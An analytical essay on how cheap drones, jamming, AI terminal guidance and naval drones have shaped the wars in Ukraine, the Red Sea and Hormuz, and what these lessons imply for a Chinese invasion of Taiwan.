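Defense was already strong in Ukraine before small drones became so common. In the summer of 2023, Ukraine attacked southward through Robotyne with Western armored vehicles. Mines stopped many of them, and Russian crews then hit the stranded vehicles with drones. Russian forces also used artillery, glide bombs and attack helicopters firing missiles with a range of 9 km. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans attribute the advance's heavy losses to this combination. Drones contributed, but an attacker with no way to deal with the mines would have struggled anyway.

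The 80% casualty share needs the same caution. Russian firepower, mostly artillery, caused more than 70% of Ukrainian losses in 2022. If drones now cause the casualties that shells used to cause, their share can rise from almost nothing to 80% without the battlefield becoming much deadlier. But drones reach farther than most guns and can chase a moving target, which is probably why both armies have had to spread out so much.

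Kaushal and Cranny-Evans tested whether drones had replaced artillery. They compared weekly counts of Russian shelling with strikes by the Lancet, a Russian one-way attack drone, in three parts of the front over about 130 weeks. Shelling tended to be somewhat lower in weeks with more Lancet strikes, with correlations of about −0.3. They also tested whether increases in strikes came before drops in shelling. The results pointed in that direction but were too weak to rule out chance. The strike data came from a pro-Russian website, so the correlation depends on which strikes its operators chose to record.

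Russia kept using its other weapons. In 2024 it dropped more than 40,000 guided glide bombs and at times fired about 45,000 artillery rounds a day. FPV drones often fail. In one set of figures that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite, 43% of FPV missions hit their target, while jamming defeated about 31% and another 10% failed to explode.

Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, thinks skeptics give too much weight to the older weapons. He argues that no earlier military revolution made everything else obsolete, and that the sign of one is that established methods stop producing the results armies expect. The decline of large armored attacks in Ukraine fits his description, but it began when mines and artillery were doing much to stop them, so drones don't fully explain it.

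Manpower also explains some of the results on the battlefield. When Russia crossed the border north of Kharkiv in May 2024, it quickly advanced about 6 km because Ukraine was short of troops and had left that sector lightly defended. In 2026 the shortage began to affect Russia too. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine was killing or seriously wounding more Russian soldiers than Moscow could recruit. Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, told the newspaper that Russian tactics depend on a large advantage in manpower. Drones helped reduce that advantage, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of manpower.

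### Why the advantage changed hands

Lee thinks Russia narrowed Ukraine's lead in drones in 2025, which contributed to Russian gains that year, and that Ukraine then pulled ahead again. Losing Starlink hurt Russia badly because it had no equivalent, while Ukraine kept its access. Ukrainian units also became better at stopping infiltration.

Some of Russia's trouble was organizational. It tried to recruit students as drone operators but reached only 16% of its target in four months, according to Putiata. Rubicon lowered its entry standards as it grew. Commanders also moved drone units from ordinary brigades into a central force, which left the brigades with fewer drones for attack or defense.

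The price of cable also mattered, because Russia relied heavily on FPV drones controlled through fiber-optic cable, which jamming can't disrupt. A 50 km spool rose in price from about $300 to $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. Both armies buy most of their cable from China, but Ukraine is less dependent on cable.

These explanations come largely from a serving Ukrainian operator and an analyst speaking to a Ukrainian newspaper, though ISW gives a similar account of Starlink. They fit Stephen Biddle's emphasis on skill and organization, but neither army's recent attacks have produced the occasional breakthroughs he would expect.

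### Defender's advantage or leader's advantage

Neither side has won ground quickly even when it had the advantage, which suggests that drones do not simply favor the side with more of them and better crews. Russia gained about 0.6% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, a strong year for it. When Ukraine had the lead, Russia lost 257 km² from September through November 2026, about 0.2% of the land it occupied, according to Black Bird Group. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judges it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region, had run out of strength. Even so, Ukraine made no territorial gains in the last week of November.

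Drones have strengthened a defense that mines and artillery had already made strong, and a lead in drones has determined which side slowly gains ground. To advance, an attacker has to weaken the defenders and then move troops across the space between the two armies. Drones help both armies weaken each other, but they make crossing that space much harder. Defenders also have to move, mainly to bring in supplies and fresh troops, and Russia made its best progress where it stopped them from doing so.

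Chinese forces landing on Taiwan would face the same difficulty on the beaches, but Taiwan would not necessarily have the lead in drone warfare. If China had more drones and better crews, it could do to Taiwan's roads and launch teams what Russia did around Pokrovsk.

The defender's advantage may also be temporary. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that Russian military writers are looking for ways to restore movement. One idea is to use continuous precision strikes to open a corridor through the defenses, then send fast units down it before the defenders recover. Some writers want helicopters to carry those units, with drone teams landing first to suppress soldiers carrying anti-aircraft missiles. Russia is getting better at suppression, but it lacks skilled, highly mobile troops who could exploit a gap, and nobody has shown that such a corridor would stay open long enough to supply them.

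## Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Much of the drone war in Ukraine has been a contest over the radio link between a drone and its pilot. This matters to Taiwan because the outer layer of Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan works only if drones can find and hit ships without a link. Both armies in Ukraine have tried to get around jamming by replacing the radio with a cable or by giving the drone software that can finish the attack by itself.

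### What jamming and spoofing do

An FPV drone needs two radio signals, one to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and one to carry the camera's picture back. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies. If the noise drowns out the commands, the pilot can't steer, and if it drowns out the video, the pilot can't see. Either way, the drone usually crashes or misses.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable target within about 200 to 300 m, and larger stations that disrupt links over much wider areas. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 300 m in about 11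 seconds, but the pilot makes the finest corrections during that time. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too.

The link can also fail without jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 m in that time.

Long-range drones have a different weakness, because they rely on satellite navigation. Jamming blocks the satellites' signals so that the drone can't determine its position, while spoofing imitates them so that it calculates a wrong one. If spoofing makes a drone's position appear 5 km east of where it really is, the autopilot turns west to correct the error and the drone comes down about 5 km west of its target. According to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, Russia improved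 its navigation receivers enough that Ukraine had to rely more on spoofing and on corrupted data that overloads the receiver.

Drones can navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s (Molfar Intelligence Institute, 2026, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*). Ukrainian long-range drones now use it to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 km wide, on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. Russia has fitted Geran drones with a similar system that uses Google map imagery (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says such drones can steer by lit highways at night, and he thinks Ukraine may have to rethink its blackouts (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare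 With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*).

### Control by cable

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio jammers have no effect on them. The drone also sends out no radio signal that the enemy could use to find its crew. Armies have guided missiles by wire for decades, but Russia surprised Ukraine in mid-2024 by using cable on cheap drones in large numbers.

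Most drones still used radio, and fiber-optic cable has drawbacks, so Kostiuk and colleagues overstate the case when they say that fiber-optic drones made electronic warfare obsolete. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range to its length. It also became expensive, and a 50 km spool now costs seven times as much as a basic radio-controlled FPV.

### How terminal guidance works

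The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module for FPV drones that costs about $50 to $100. It has a camera and a small computer, and it fits in place of the drone's usual front camera. The pilot flies toward the target area by radio and looks for a target in an enlarged part of the video. When a truck appears, the pilot flips a switch and a red square closes around it. One program then tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone toward it. A neural network keeps updating the truck's outline as it moves.

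If the link fails after the pilot locks on to a target, the drone keeps going. While the link holds, some systems let the pilot nudge the drone toward a weak spot such as thin armor. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot locked on to an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick. The Fourth Law's software handles about the last 500 m of the flight, so the pilot can lock on before the drone enters a 300 m jamming zone.

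It helps much less if wide-area jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, partly addresses this by letting the pilot order the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.

Terminal guidance steers a drone to a target that a person has already chosen. It doesn't search for targets or judge which ones are worth attacking, and it doesn't protect the drone from guns or nets. It can also lose the target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Tracking software follows a pattern in the image, so when smoke, shadow or a tree changes the pattern, it may lock on to something similar nearby.

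Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary cameras and infrared sensors. Both armies also use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys. CSIS reports that the software can help pick out decoys that fool the human eye, but that decoys and camouflage also confuse it, so developers keep retraining it on new footage. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the systems his unit tested were "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly.

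### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

According to CSIS, onboard guidance raises the share of drones that hit from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. One hit takes nearly seven drones at 15% and fewer than two at 75%. The costs in the table are based on a $350 radio-controlled drone. The third row uses a more modest claim by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, that the company's module makes FPV drones two to three times as effective (dev.ua, *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*).

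| | Cost of one drone | Share that hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control only | $350 | 15% | 6.7 | about $2,330 |
| With module, at the CSIS rate | $400–450 | 75% | 1.3 | about $530–600 |
| With module, at the founder's claim | $400–450 | 30–45% | 2.2–3.3 | about $890–1,500 |
| With a 50 km cable at $2,500 | $2,850 | 100% (assumed) | 1 | $2,850 |

The CSIS figures come from interviews. People from several military organizations and companies agreed on them, but some of those people sell the technology. Manufacturers usually have reason to exaggerate, so Azhnyuk's lower figure deserves some weight. It is also unclear whether the 70–80% covers every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on.

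Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite figures that allow a rough check of the 75% hit rate. In those figures, 43% of FPV missions hit and jamming stopped 31%. Without jamming, about 62% would have hit if the jammed drones had done as well as the others. Reaching 75% would require guidance to fix pilots' mistakes as well, and it probably does fix some of them. CSIS found that FPV missions usually have a success rate of only 10–15%, while very skilled pilots manage 30–50%. Soldiers can learn the automatic mode in a day or less, so the module should help inexperienced crews most.

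The drones can also hit a target without disabling it. They strike within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius," so they will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where it is weakest. If only half of the hits disabled the target, every cost in the table's last column would double.

Adding a $100 module to a $350 drone lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate from 15% to just over 19%, so the module is worth buying even if most of the claimed gain is wrong. Cable is harder to justify at 2026 prices, since a cable-guided drone that never missed would still cost more per hit than a plain radio-controlled one. At the old price of $300 a spool, cable was cheaper per hit than radio control if it hit more than 28% of the time. Shorter spools cost less, and crews may still pay for cable where jamming is so dense that radio-controlled drones rarely get through.

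### From a small share to mass use

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, equal to 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones of all kinds it produced that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. Breaking Defense (2025) expected this to bring a twelve-fold increase in "killing power," which looks too high. If the guided half hit 75% of the time and the unguided half 15%, the average would be 45%, three times the rate without guidance.

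The change came later than planned. In June 2025 ISW found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said it was mediocre on front-line drones, whose cameras couldn't recognize targets 500 m away. Both sides were turning to fiber-optic drones instead. But Ukraine said that the drones it used against Russian military aircraft found and struck them with AI after losing signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

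ISW and CSIS disagree less than they seem to. CSIS mostly described what a guided drone could do, while ISW looked at how many of those drones the armies had and how well the drones worked in everyday use. CSIS itself said in its study that fully autonomous systems weren't yet on the battlefield.

Guidance then spread quickly. By November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot near Kharkiv had described hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away, a strike he thought impossible without AI (The Gaze, *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*). Fixed-wing drones that attack roads and depots behind the front got the technology on a large scale in 2026 (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). The best known is the $5,000 Hornet, used against Russian supply lines. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and most of the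 strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to a defense source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*.

ISW had recorded a hint of this a year earlier, when the same Ukrainian manufacturer said that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The main difficulty with small quadcopters was getting them close enough to a target. Supply trucks are also easier targets than dug-in troops. Russia can put a jammer on a tank, but equipping every truck on hundreds of kilometers of road would cost far more. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, counts 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 and says that Russian jamming has not kept up.

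The drones are immune to jamming only during the final attack, although RSIS calls them immune because they need no link to an operator. A drone first has to reach the right stretch of road, and jamming can send it off course if it relies on satellite navigation. Autonomy also doesn't explain all of Ukraine's success, because its access to Starlink, which is very hard to jam, helped as well. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones followed pre-programmed routes, while pilots controlled those sent against valuable targets.

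The sequence of changes fits the prediction that an advantage in drones lasts only until the enemy adapts. Jamming weakened radio-controlled drones, cable got around the jamming, cable became expensive, and onboard software then did much of the same job for less than $100. Defenders have responded by shooting drones down or catching them in nets. Kostiuk and colleagues expect these physical defenses to matter more as jamming matters less.

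### Who picks the target

Kostiuk and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that people still choose most targets. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described drones that pilots fly by hand until software takes over near the target. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. In October, a member of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the target.

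The exceptions are becoming more common, however. In 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 self-targeting drones a day, probably V2Us. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing three people, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its target itself. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a commercial Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage.

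Ukraine is also moving toward autonomous drones. Its Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, an American-made drone that can attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua. In Komersant.ua's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi says that drones attacked without an operator in tests near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov calls cheap drones that search for and destroy targets "the next step" in dev.ua's *Fedorov*. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

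Guided and autonomous drones are also becoming harder to distinguish. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that he may not see the target when the AI detects it a kilometer away and marks it with a square. A pilot who approves a target he can't make out has chosen it only in a weak sense.

### Lessons for a strait

Ships are easier to see than targets on the front in Ukraine. A 200 m transport is nearly 30 times the length of a tank, so a camera that can recognize a tank at 1 km could pick out the ship from more than 20 km in clear air. No hills block the radio signal between a drone over the water and an antenna on Taiwan's shore. Most transports move at less than 30 km/h, and the VGI-9 can follow targets moving at up to 80 km/h.

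Ukraine's experience applies best to the last few kilometers before the beach. There a pilot could see a landing craft, lock on and let the software steer the drone the rest of the way. Drones controlled through fiber-optic cable would work well too, since open water has nothing to snag the cable and a few kilometers of it should cost far less than 50 km. But China makes most of the cable that both armies in Ukraine use, so Taiwan would have to stockpile its own or find other suppliers before a war.

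The outer layer, 40 to 80 km from shore, is much harder. A drone can't navigate by pictures of the ground over open sea. A propeller drone takes about 25 minutes to fly 80 km at 180 km/h, and a ship making 15 knots can move more than 10 km in that time. Without updates on the ship's position, the drone would have to find a ship by itself. Ukraine has far more experience with software that follows a chosen target than with software that finds one, and CSIS lists sea and undersea drones among the hardest remaining challenges. Haze and darkness would make this harder. The radar seekers that Pettyjohn and Campbell prefer would cope better but cost much more than a $100 module.

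A Chinese warship can also defend itself far better than a truck can. It has enough electrical power to jam drones from much farther away than 300 m, and guidance does not protect drones from its guns and missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell assumed that half of the working drones in a raid would get through the defenses and hit. Even if guidance at sea matched the 75% success rate that CSIS reported on land, two-thirds of the drones would have to survive the defenses for half to hit. They would also need to hit a radar, the bridge or the waterline, because a small warhead that hits elsewhere on a 200 m hull may do little damage.

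Ukraine's software also works partly because its developers constantly get new combat footage and can retrain it within weeks. Taiwan has no such supply. It can photograph Chinese ships in peacetime, but it can't know which decoys, smoke or paint they would use in an invasion. Drones stored in containers for three years would be running three-year-old software unless Taiwan kept updating them. Footage from the first hours of fighting would help only if crews could load the retrained software onto thousands of scattered drones after Chinese strikes had cut many of their links.

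## Sea denial in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and Hormuz

Three recent conflicts have tested whether a weaker side can use cheap weapons to deny the sea to a stronger navy, which means stopping that navy from using an area without necessarily controlling it. Ukraine had almost no warships but drove Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. The Houthis in the Red Sea and Iran in the Strait of Hormuz scared off much of the merchant traffic but did little damage to the American warships that came to protect it.

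### Ukraine and the Black Sea Fleet

In 2022 the Russian navy was supposed to support the army's advance along Ukraine's southern coast, protect supply lines in Crimea and blockade Ukrainian ports, according to Reichardt's *Towards a Layered Denial Strategy*, an article for a U.S. Defense Department institute in Hawaii. Ukraine had lost most of its navy when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine's first big success at sea came in April 2022, when two cruise missiles sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet.

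Late that year Ukraine began attacking Sevastopol, the main Russian base in Crimea, with uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), small fast boats packed with explosives. The first attacks did limited damage because the boats broke down, lost their links or ran into Russian defenses. Later models had a longer range, could reach about 40 knots and cost around $250,000 each. Reichardt, who relies on other writers' counts, lists 13 successful attacks on Russian ships and infrastructure in 2023.

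Russia moved much of the fleet east to Novorossiysk, about 580 km from Odesa. USVs and cruise missiles both contributed to the move. In September 2023 Ukrainian cruise missiles hit a landing ship, a submarine and the fleet's headquarters in Sevastopol. In July 2023 Russia had left the agreement that let grain ships reach Ukraine's ports. Ukraine opened its own route along the western shore, through Romanian and Bulgarian waters, and Russian warships did not come close enough to stop the traffic.

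In February 2024 Ukrainian USVs sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*, and in March they sank the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. *PLA Insights from Ukraine’s Asymmetric USV Operations* (Cheung and Au, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study of Chinese military writing, puts the cost of the *Sergei Kotov* at about $65 million and the cost of each Magura V5, the USV that sank it, at under $300,000. Ukraine has sent these boats out in packs of up to 12, and 12 of them would have cost less than $3.6 million.

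The *Kotov* example makes USVs look more effective than they were, because Russia reported repelling USV attacks on the same ship twice in 2023. Chinese researchers estimated that roughly half of Ukraine's USV attacks up to the end of 2024 had significant military results. If a full pack succeeds half the time, Ukraine spends about $7 million per success, a ninth of the *Kotov*'s price. But the researchers counted damage to infrastructure as well as ships, and they may have missed failed attacks that neither side announced.

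The estimate also applies to attacks, not individual boats. If each boat in a pack of 12 had a 6% chance of hitting, the pack would still score at least one hit about half the time. Taiwan could therefore need many more boats than the estimate seems to suggest.

According to Cheung and Au, Chinese analysts found that all the successful attacks were surprise attacks at night. The Magura sits so low in the water that it looks about the size of a small bird on radar, and sailors often have to spot it by eye. An invasion fleet would expect an attack and could choose to cross in daylight. The same analysts point out that USVs still need a remote operator and may become useless when jamming cuts the link. Most shipboard jammers, however, cope badly with satellite links because they are designed to stop sea-skimming missiles. Ukraine has also added automatic targeting that is harder to jam.

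### Russia's adaptation

Russia's most important adaptation was moving the ships. It also put barriers across the entrance to Sevastopol, which the Chinese analysts consider effective, and tried to find USVs by tracing their control signals. Russian aircraft and helicopters hunted the USVs, so Ukraine armed some of the boats with anti-aircraft missiles. Reichardt credits the armed boats with shooting down two helicopters near Crimea and a Su-30 fighter. Ukraine has also tested USVs as carriers for FPV drones.

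Russia copied the weapon too. In August 2025 one of its naval drones sank the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship *Simferopol* near the mouth of the Danube. That December Ukraine said that an underwater drone had crippled a Russian submarine in Novorossiysk harbor, but Russia denied it. In mid-2026 Reichardt judged that Russia was still struggling to cope with Ukraine's attacks.

Russian ships could still fire long-range cruise missiles from the eastern Black Sea, and Russia went on bombing Ukraine's ports from the air. Ukraine had denied Russia the waters it needed for a close blockade or a landing, but Ukraine could not use the whole sea freely either.

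Reichardt cites a count of 21 hits on Russian ships, ten of which sank. That is about one hit every six weeks over the two and a half years from late 2022. In Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan, eight raids would have to damage about 80 ships during a single invasion. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Russia could pull its ships out of reach and leave Ukraine with fewer targets, whereas China could not withdraw its invasion fleet without giving up the landing.

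### The Houthis in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. They used aerial drones, cruise and ballistic missiles, and USVs. By January 2025 they had attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sinking two, seizing one and killing four sailors. In July 2025 they sank two more.

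Most of the ships they attacked therefore survived, but traffic through the Suez Canal still fell by about half, from about 26,000 ships in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2024, as shipping companies sent their vessels around southern Africa. A shipowner can avoid the Red Sea by using more fuel and sailing for an extra week or two, so even a small chance of losing a ship and its crew was enough to change the route.

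The attacks had much less effect on warships. American and European navies shot down most of what came near them, and no American warship was hit, although a destroyer had to use its last-ditch automatic gun against a cruise missile in January 2024. A year later, the admiral in charge of the U.S. Navy's surface fleet said its ships had fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors in about 15 months, along with 160 shells and around 20 other missiles. At roughly $2 million per SM-2 and $4 million per SM-6, those 200 interceptors cost about $560 million.

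Brookings' *A sinking feeling* (2026) describes cases in which the Navy used a $2 million missile to stop a $20,000 drone. The missile cost 100 times as much as the drone, but the Navy was protecting destroyers that cost over $2 billion each, so the price was worth paying as long as it had missiles left. The supply of missiles was a tighter limit than their price. A common type of American destroyer has 96 launch cells and normally has to go to port to refill them, so 200 interceptors would fill about two ships.

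The Houthis rarely fired many weapons at once, so their attacks did not show what happens when a ship runs out of interceptors. The Navy's roughly 380 shots averaged fewer than one a day. The raid that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe would send 150 weapons at a fleet in one attack. Warships that coped well in the Red Sea might do much worse against such a raid, though a Chinese fleet would also have far more ships and interceptors.

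American air strikes in early 2025 led the Houthis to agree to stop attacking American ships, but not to end their campaign. They suspended attacks on shipping after the Gaza ceasefire that October, and many shipping companies were slow to return. Mann, a retired Indian general, concludes in *Contesting the Littoral Terrain* (August 2026) that the United States failed to sustain freedom of movement in the Red Sea despite consistent tactical success.

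### Mines and traffic in the Strait of Hormuz

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is 34 km wide at its narrowest and carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran fired missiles and drones at merchant ships, sent USVs and speedboats after them, jammed satellite navigation, seized several vessels and laid mines. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero within days. In 2025, an average of about 138 ships a day had passed through the strait.

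The mines were the cheapest part of the closure. In *The Short-War Illusion* (*Lawfare*, 2026), former CIA analyst Curlee notes that an Iranian contact mine can cost as little as $1,500. In 1988 one such mine crippled the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*, and repairs took 18 months and cost $96 million.

American officials believed that air strikes had destroyed 90% of Iran's mines, according to RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Yet the risk that a few had reached the water helped paralyze traffic. In June the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, estimated that about 80 mines lay in the normal lanes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). At $1,500 each, they would cost $120,000, though more advanced types cost much more. Ships that still made the trip used either a channel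 near Oman, coordinated by the United States, or one near Iran's coast, controlled by Iran.

Clearing the lanes took the Americans months. In 1991, the United States and its allies swept about 900 mines from Kuwaiti waters in 51 days, but they had Iraq's maps. Iran provided no maps and claimed that it couldn't locate all its mines, which Curlee considers a deliberate way to frighten shippers and insurers.

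In August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, announced that divers, commandos and aircraft had cleared the mines from the Strait of Hormuz's shipping lanes. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines from Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, kept its threat rating at "severe" and still warned of drifting and uncharted mines. American forces helped a total of 37 vessels through the strait on August 25 and 26.

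The clearance gives a rough test of how much the mines mattered by themselves, since traffic should have recovered quickly if they had been the main obstacle. INTERTANKO, a trade group for tanker owners, warned that clearance was "not sufficient on its own" (Schuler, *INTERTANKO*, 2026). In late September, an average of about 17 commodity ships a day were crossing, compared with about 125 large commercial ships before the war, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Shipping Traffic Remains Well Below Recent Average* (2026). Iran was still attacking tankers, so drones and missiles could keep shipping companies away without many mines.

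Transponder-based counts of ships crossing Hormuz exclude those that turn their transponders off to avoid detection. In early December, about eight visible ships crossed a day, 6% of the pre-war level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). But gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026), using data from the energy-tracking company Vortexa, gives an average of more than 26 tankers a day for the first part of November. Many of them had probably turned off their transponders.

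Oil flows through Hormuz had recovered to about 82% of the pre-war level by October, according to preliminary estimates that include transfers between ships outside the strait. By then Iran had attacked or seized about 100 merchant ships, counting a few attacks nobody claimed, and four ships had sunk. So Iran's weapons nearly stopped the traffic at first, but many shippers later accepted the risk for enough money. Freight and insurance costs were still near their wartime highs in November.

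### What Iran did to the American navy

American warships kept operating near the strait. In June the American military denied Iranian claims that its warships had been struck (Pitas, 2026, *US military says none of its warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*). In September Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American warship twice in two days, and the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in response, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026). Iran then claimed to have struck two destroyers, and the American military denied that too (Naval Today, 2026, *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers*). Both sides had reasons to mislead, but serious damage to a destroyer would be hard to hide for months.

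Each ship seems to have faced a modest number of weapons. The USS *Spruance* shot down 12 drones and 4 missiles during a deployment that included fighting near the strait (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). That total is about a tenth of the 150 weapons in the hypothetical Taiwanese raid.

Protecting merchant ships was harder than protecting warships. In May the United States began an operation to escort merchant ships out of the Gulf but paused it within two days. President Donald Trump attributed the pause to progress in peace talks, while Curlee says the operation had amounted to little more than routing advice. A June agreement reopened the strait but collapsed in July after more attacks on ships. American forces later helped many more vessels through, bringing the total to 1,500 by late August, according to Cooper.

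Iran's weapons also couldn't stop the United States from blockading Iran. American ships could intercept tankers well outside the strait, and Cooper said in August that Iran had exported no oil since the blockade resumed. Similarly, Taiwan's drones might close the strait to a Chinese landing force but fail to prevent Chinese warships from stopping cargo ships farther out, including off the island's east coast.

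Uncrewed vessels gave Iran another way to lay mines. Arab News' *US says it destroyed Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines* (2026) reported on November 30 that American forces had hit one such vessel before it finished. Taiwan could use USVs in the same way to replace mines that the PLA had cleared, without risking crews, but only if the vessels survived long enough to lay the new ones.

### How the Taiwan Strait differs

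These conflicts involved different tasks as well as different waters.

| | Black Sea | Red Sea | Hormuz | Taiwan Strait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger navy's task** | Blockade ports and support an invasion | Protect merchant ships | Protect merchant ships and blockade Iran | Land and supply an army, or blockade the island |
| **Distance** | About 580 km from Odesa to Novorossiysk | About 30 km across at the southern entrance | 34 km across at the narrowest point | About 130 km across at the narrowest point |
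| **Stronger navy's air cover** | Patchy | Strong | Strong | Probably strong |
| **Weaker side's supplies** | By land from Europe | By sea from Iran, plus local production | By land from its neighbors, plus local production | By sea or air only |
| **Result** | The fleet withdrew east | Canal traffic halved, and no American warship took a hit | Traffic collapsed, then partly recovered, and the U.S. reported no hits on its warships | Untested |

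Houthi and Iranian weapons had to travel only a short distance to reach ships in predictable lanes. Taiwan's would have to travel much farther to hit a fleet in the middle of the strait, though Ukraine's USVs have covered even longer distances. Taiwan's position improves as the fleet approaches the beaches, where its route also becomes predictable.

A Chinese fleet would be much larger than Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Turkey closed the Bosphorus to the warring countries' navies in 2022, so Russia could not easily replace its losses with ships from other fleets. China has the world's largest shipbuilding industry. It could lose as many ships as Russia did and still have a powerful navy, though losing ten of its largest amphibious ships would hurt an invasion much more than losing ten patrol boats.

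Merchant traffic is also a poor guide to the losses an invader would accept. If 2% of ships were lost on every trip, many shipowners would stay away, but 100 transports that kept crossing could deliver about 4,900 loads before the last one sank. At a 10% loss rate, they could deliver about 900. Curlee makes a similar distinction about mines, which can deter insurers but not a navy that is ready to take losses. Mines would mainly delay an invasion fleet, because the PLA would have to clear them under fire.

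Iran's experience under American air control is more encouraging for Taiwan, though Taiwan has much less room to hide its weapons. American aircraft couldn't find all of Iran's mobile launchers and boats, and the attacks continued for months. But Iran has more than 45 times Taiwan's area, so Chinese missiles and aircraft could concentrate on a much smaller target. Taiwan's launch crews would also have to stay within range of the few beaches the PLA could use.

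Weather would also limit small USVs in the Taiwan Strait. Cheung and Au report Chinese doubts about how well they perform in open water. The strait is often rough in winter, and a 5.5 m boat would struggle in waves that a destroyer could handle easily. Rough water would also stop landing craft, so an invasion would probably come in calm weather that suited USVs. But a blockade could continue through the winter, when the small boats would be least useful.

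Resupply may be Taiwan's greatest weakness. Ukraine imports weapons and parts by land, and Iran shares land borders with seven countries. Iran also has its own oil and gas. According to Curlee, Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy and holds only days' worth of liquefied natural gas. A long war would wear China down, but Taiwan might run out of fuel first.

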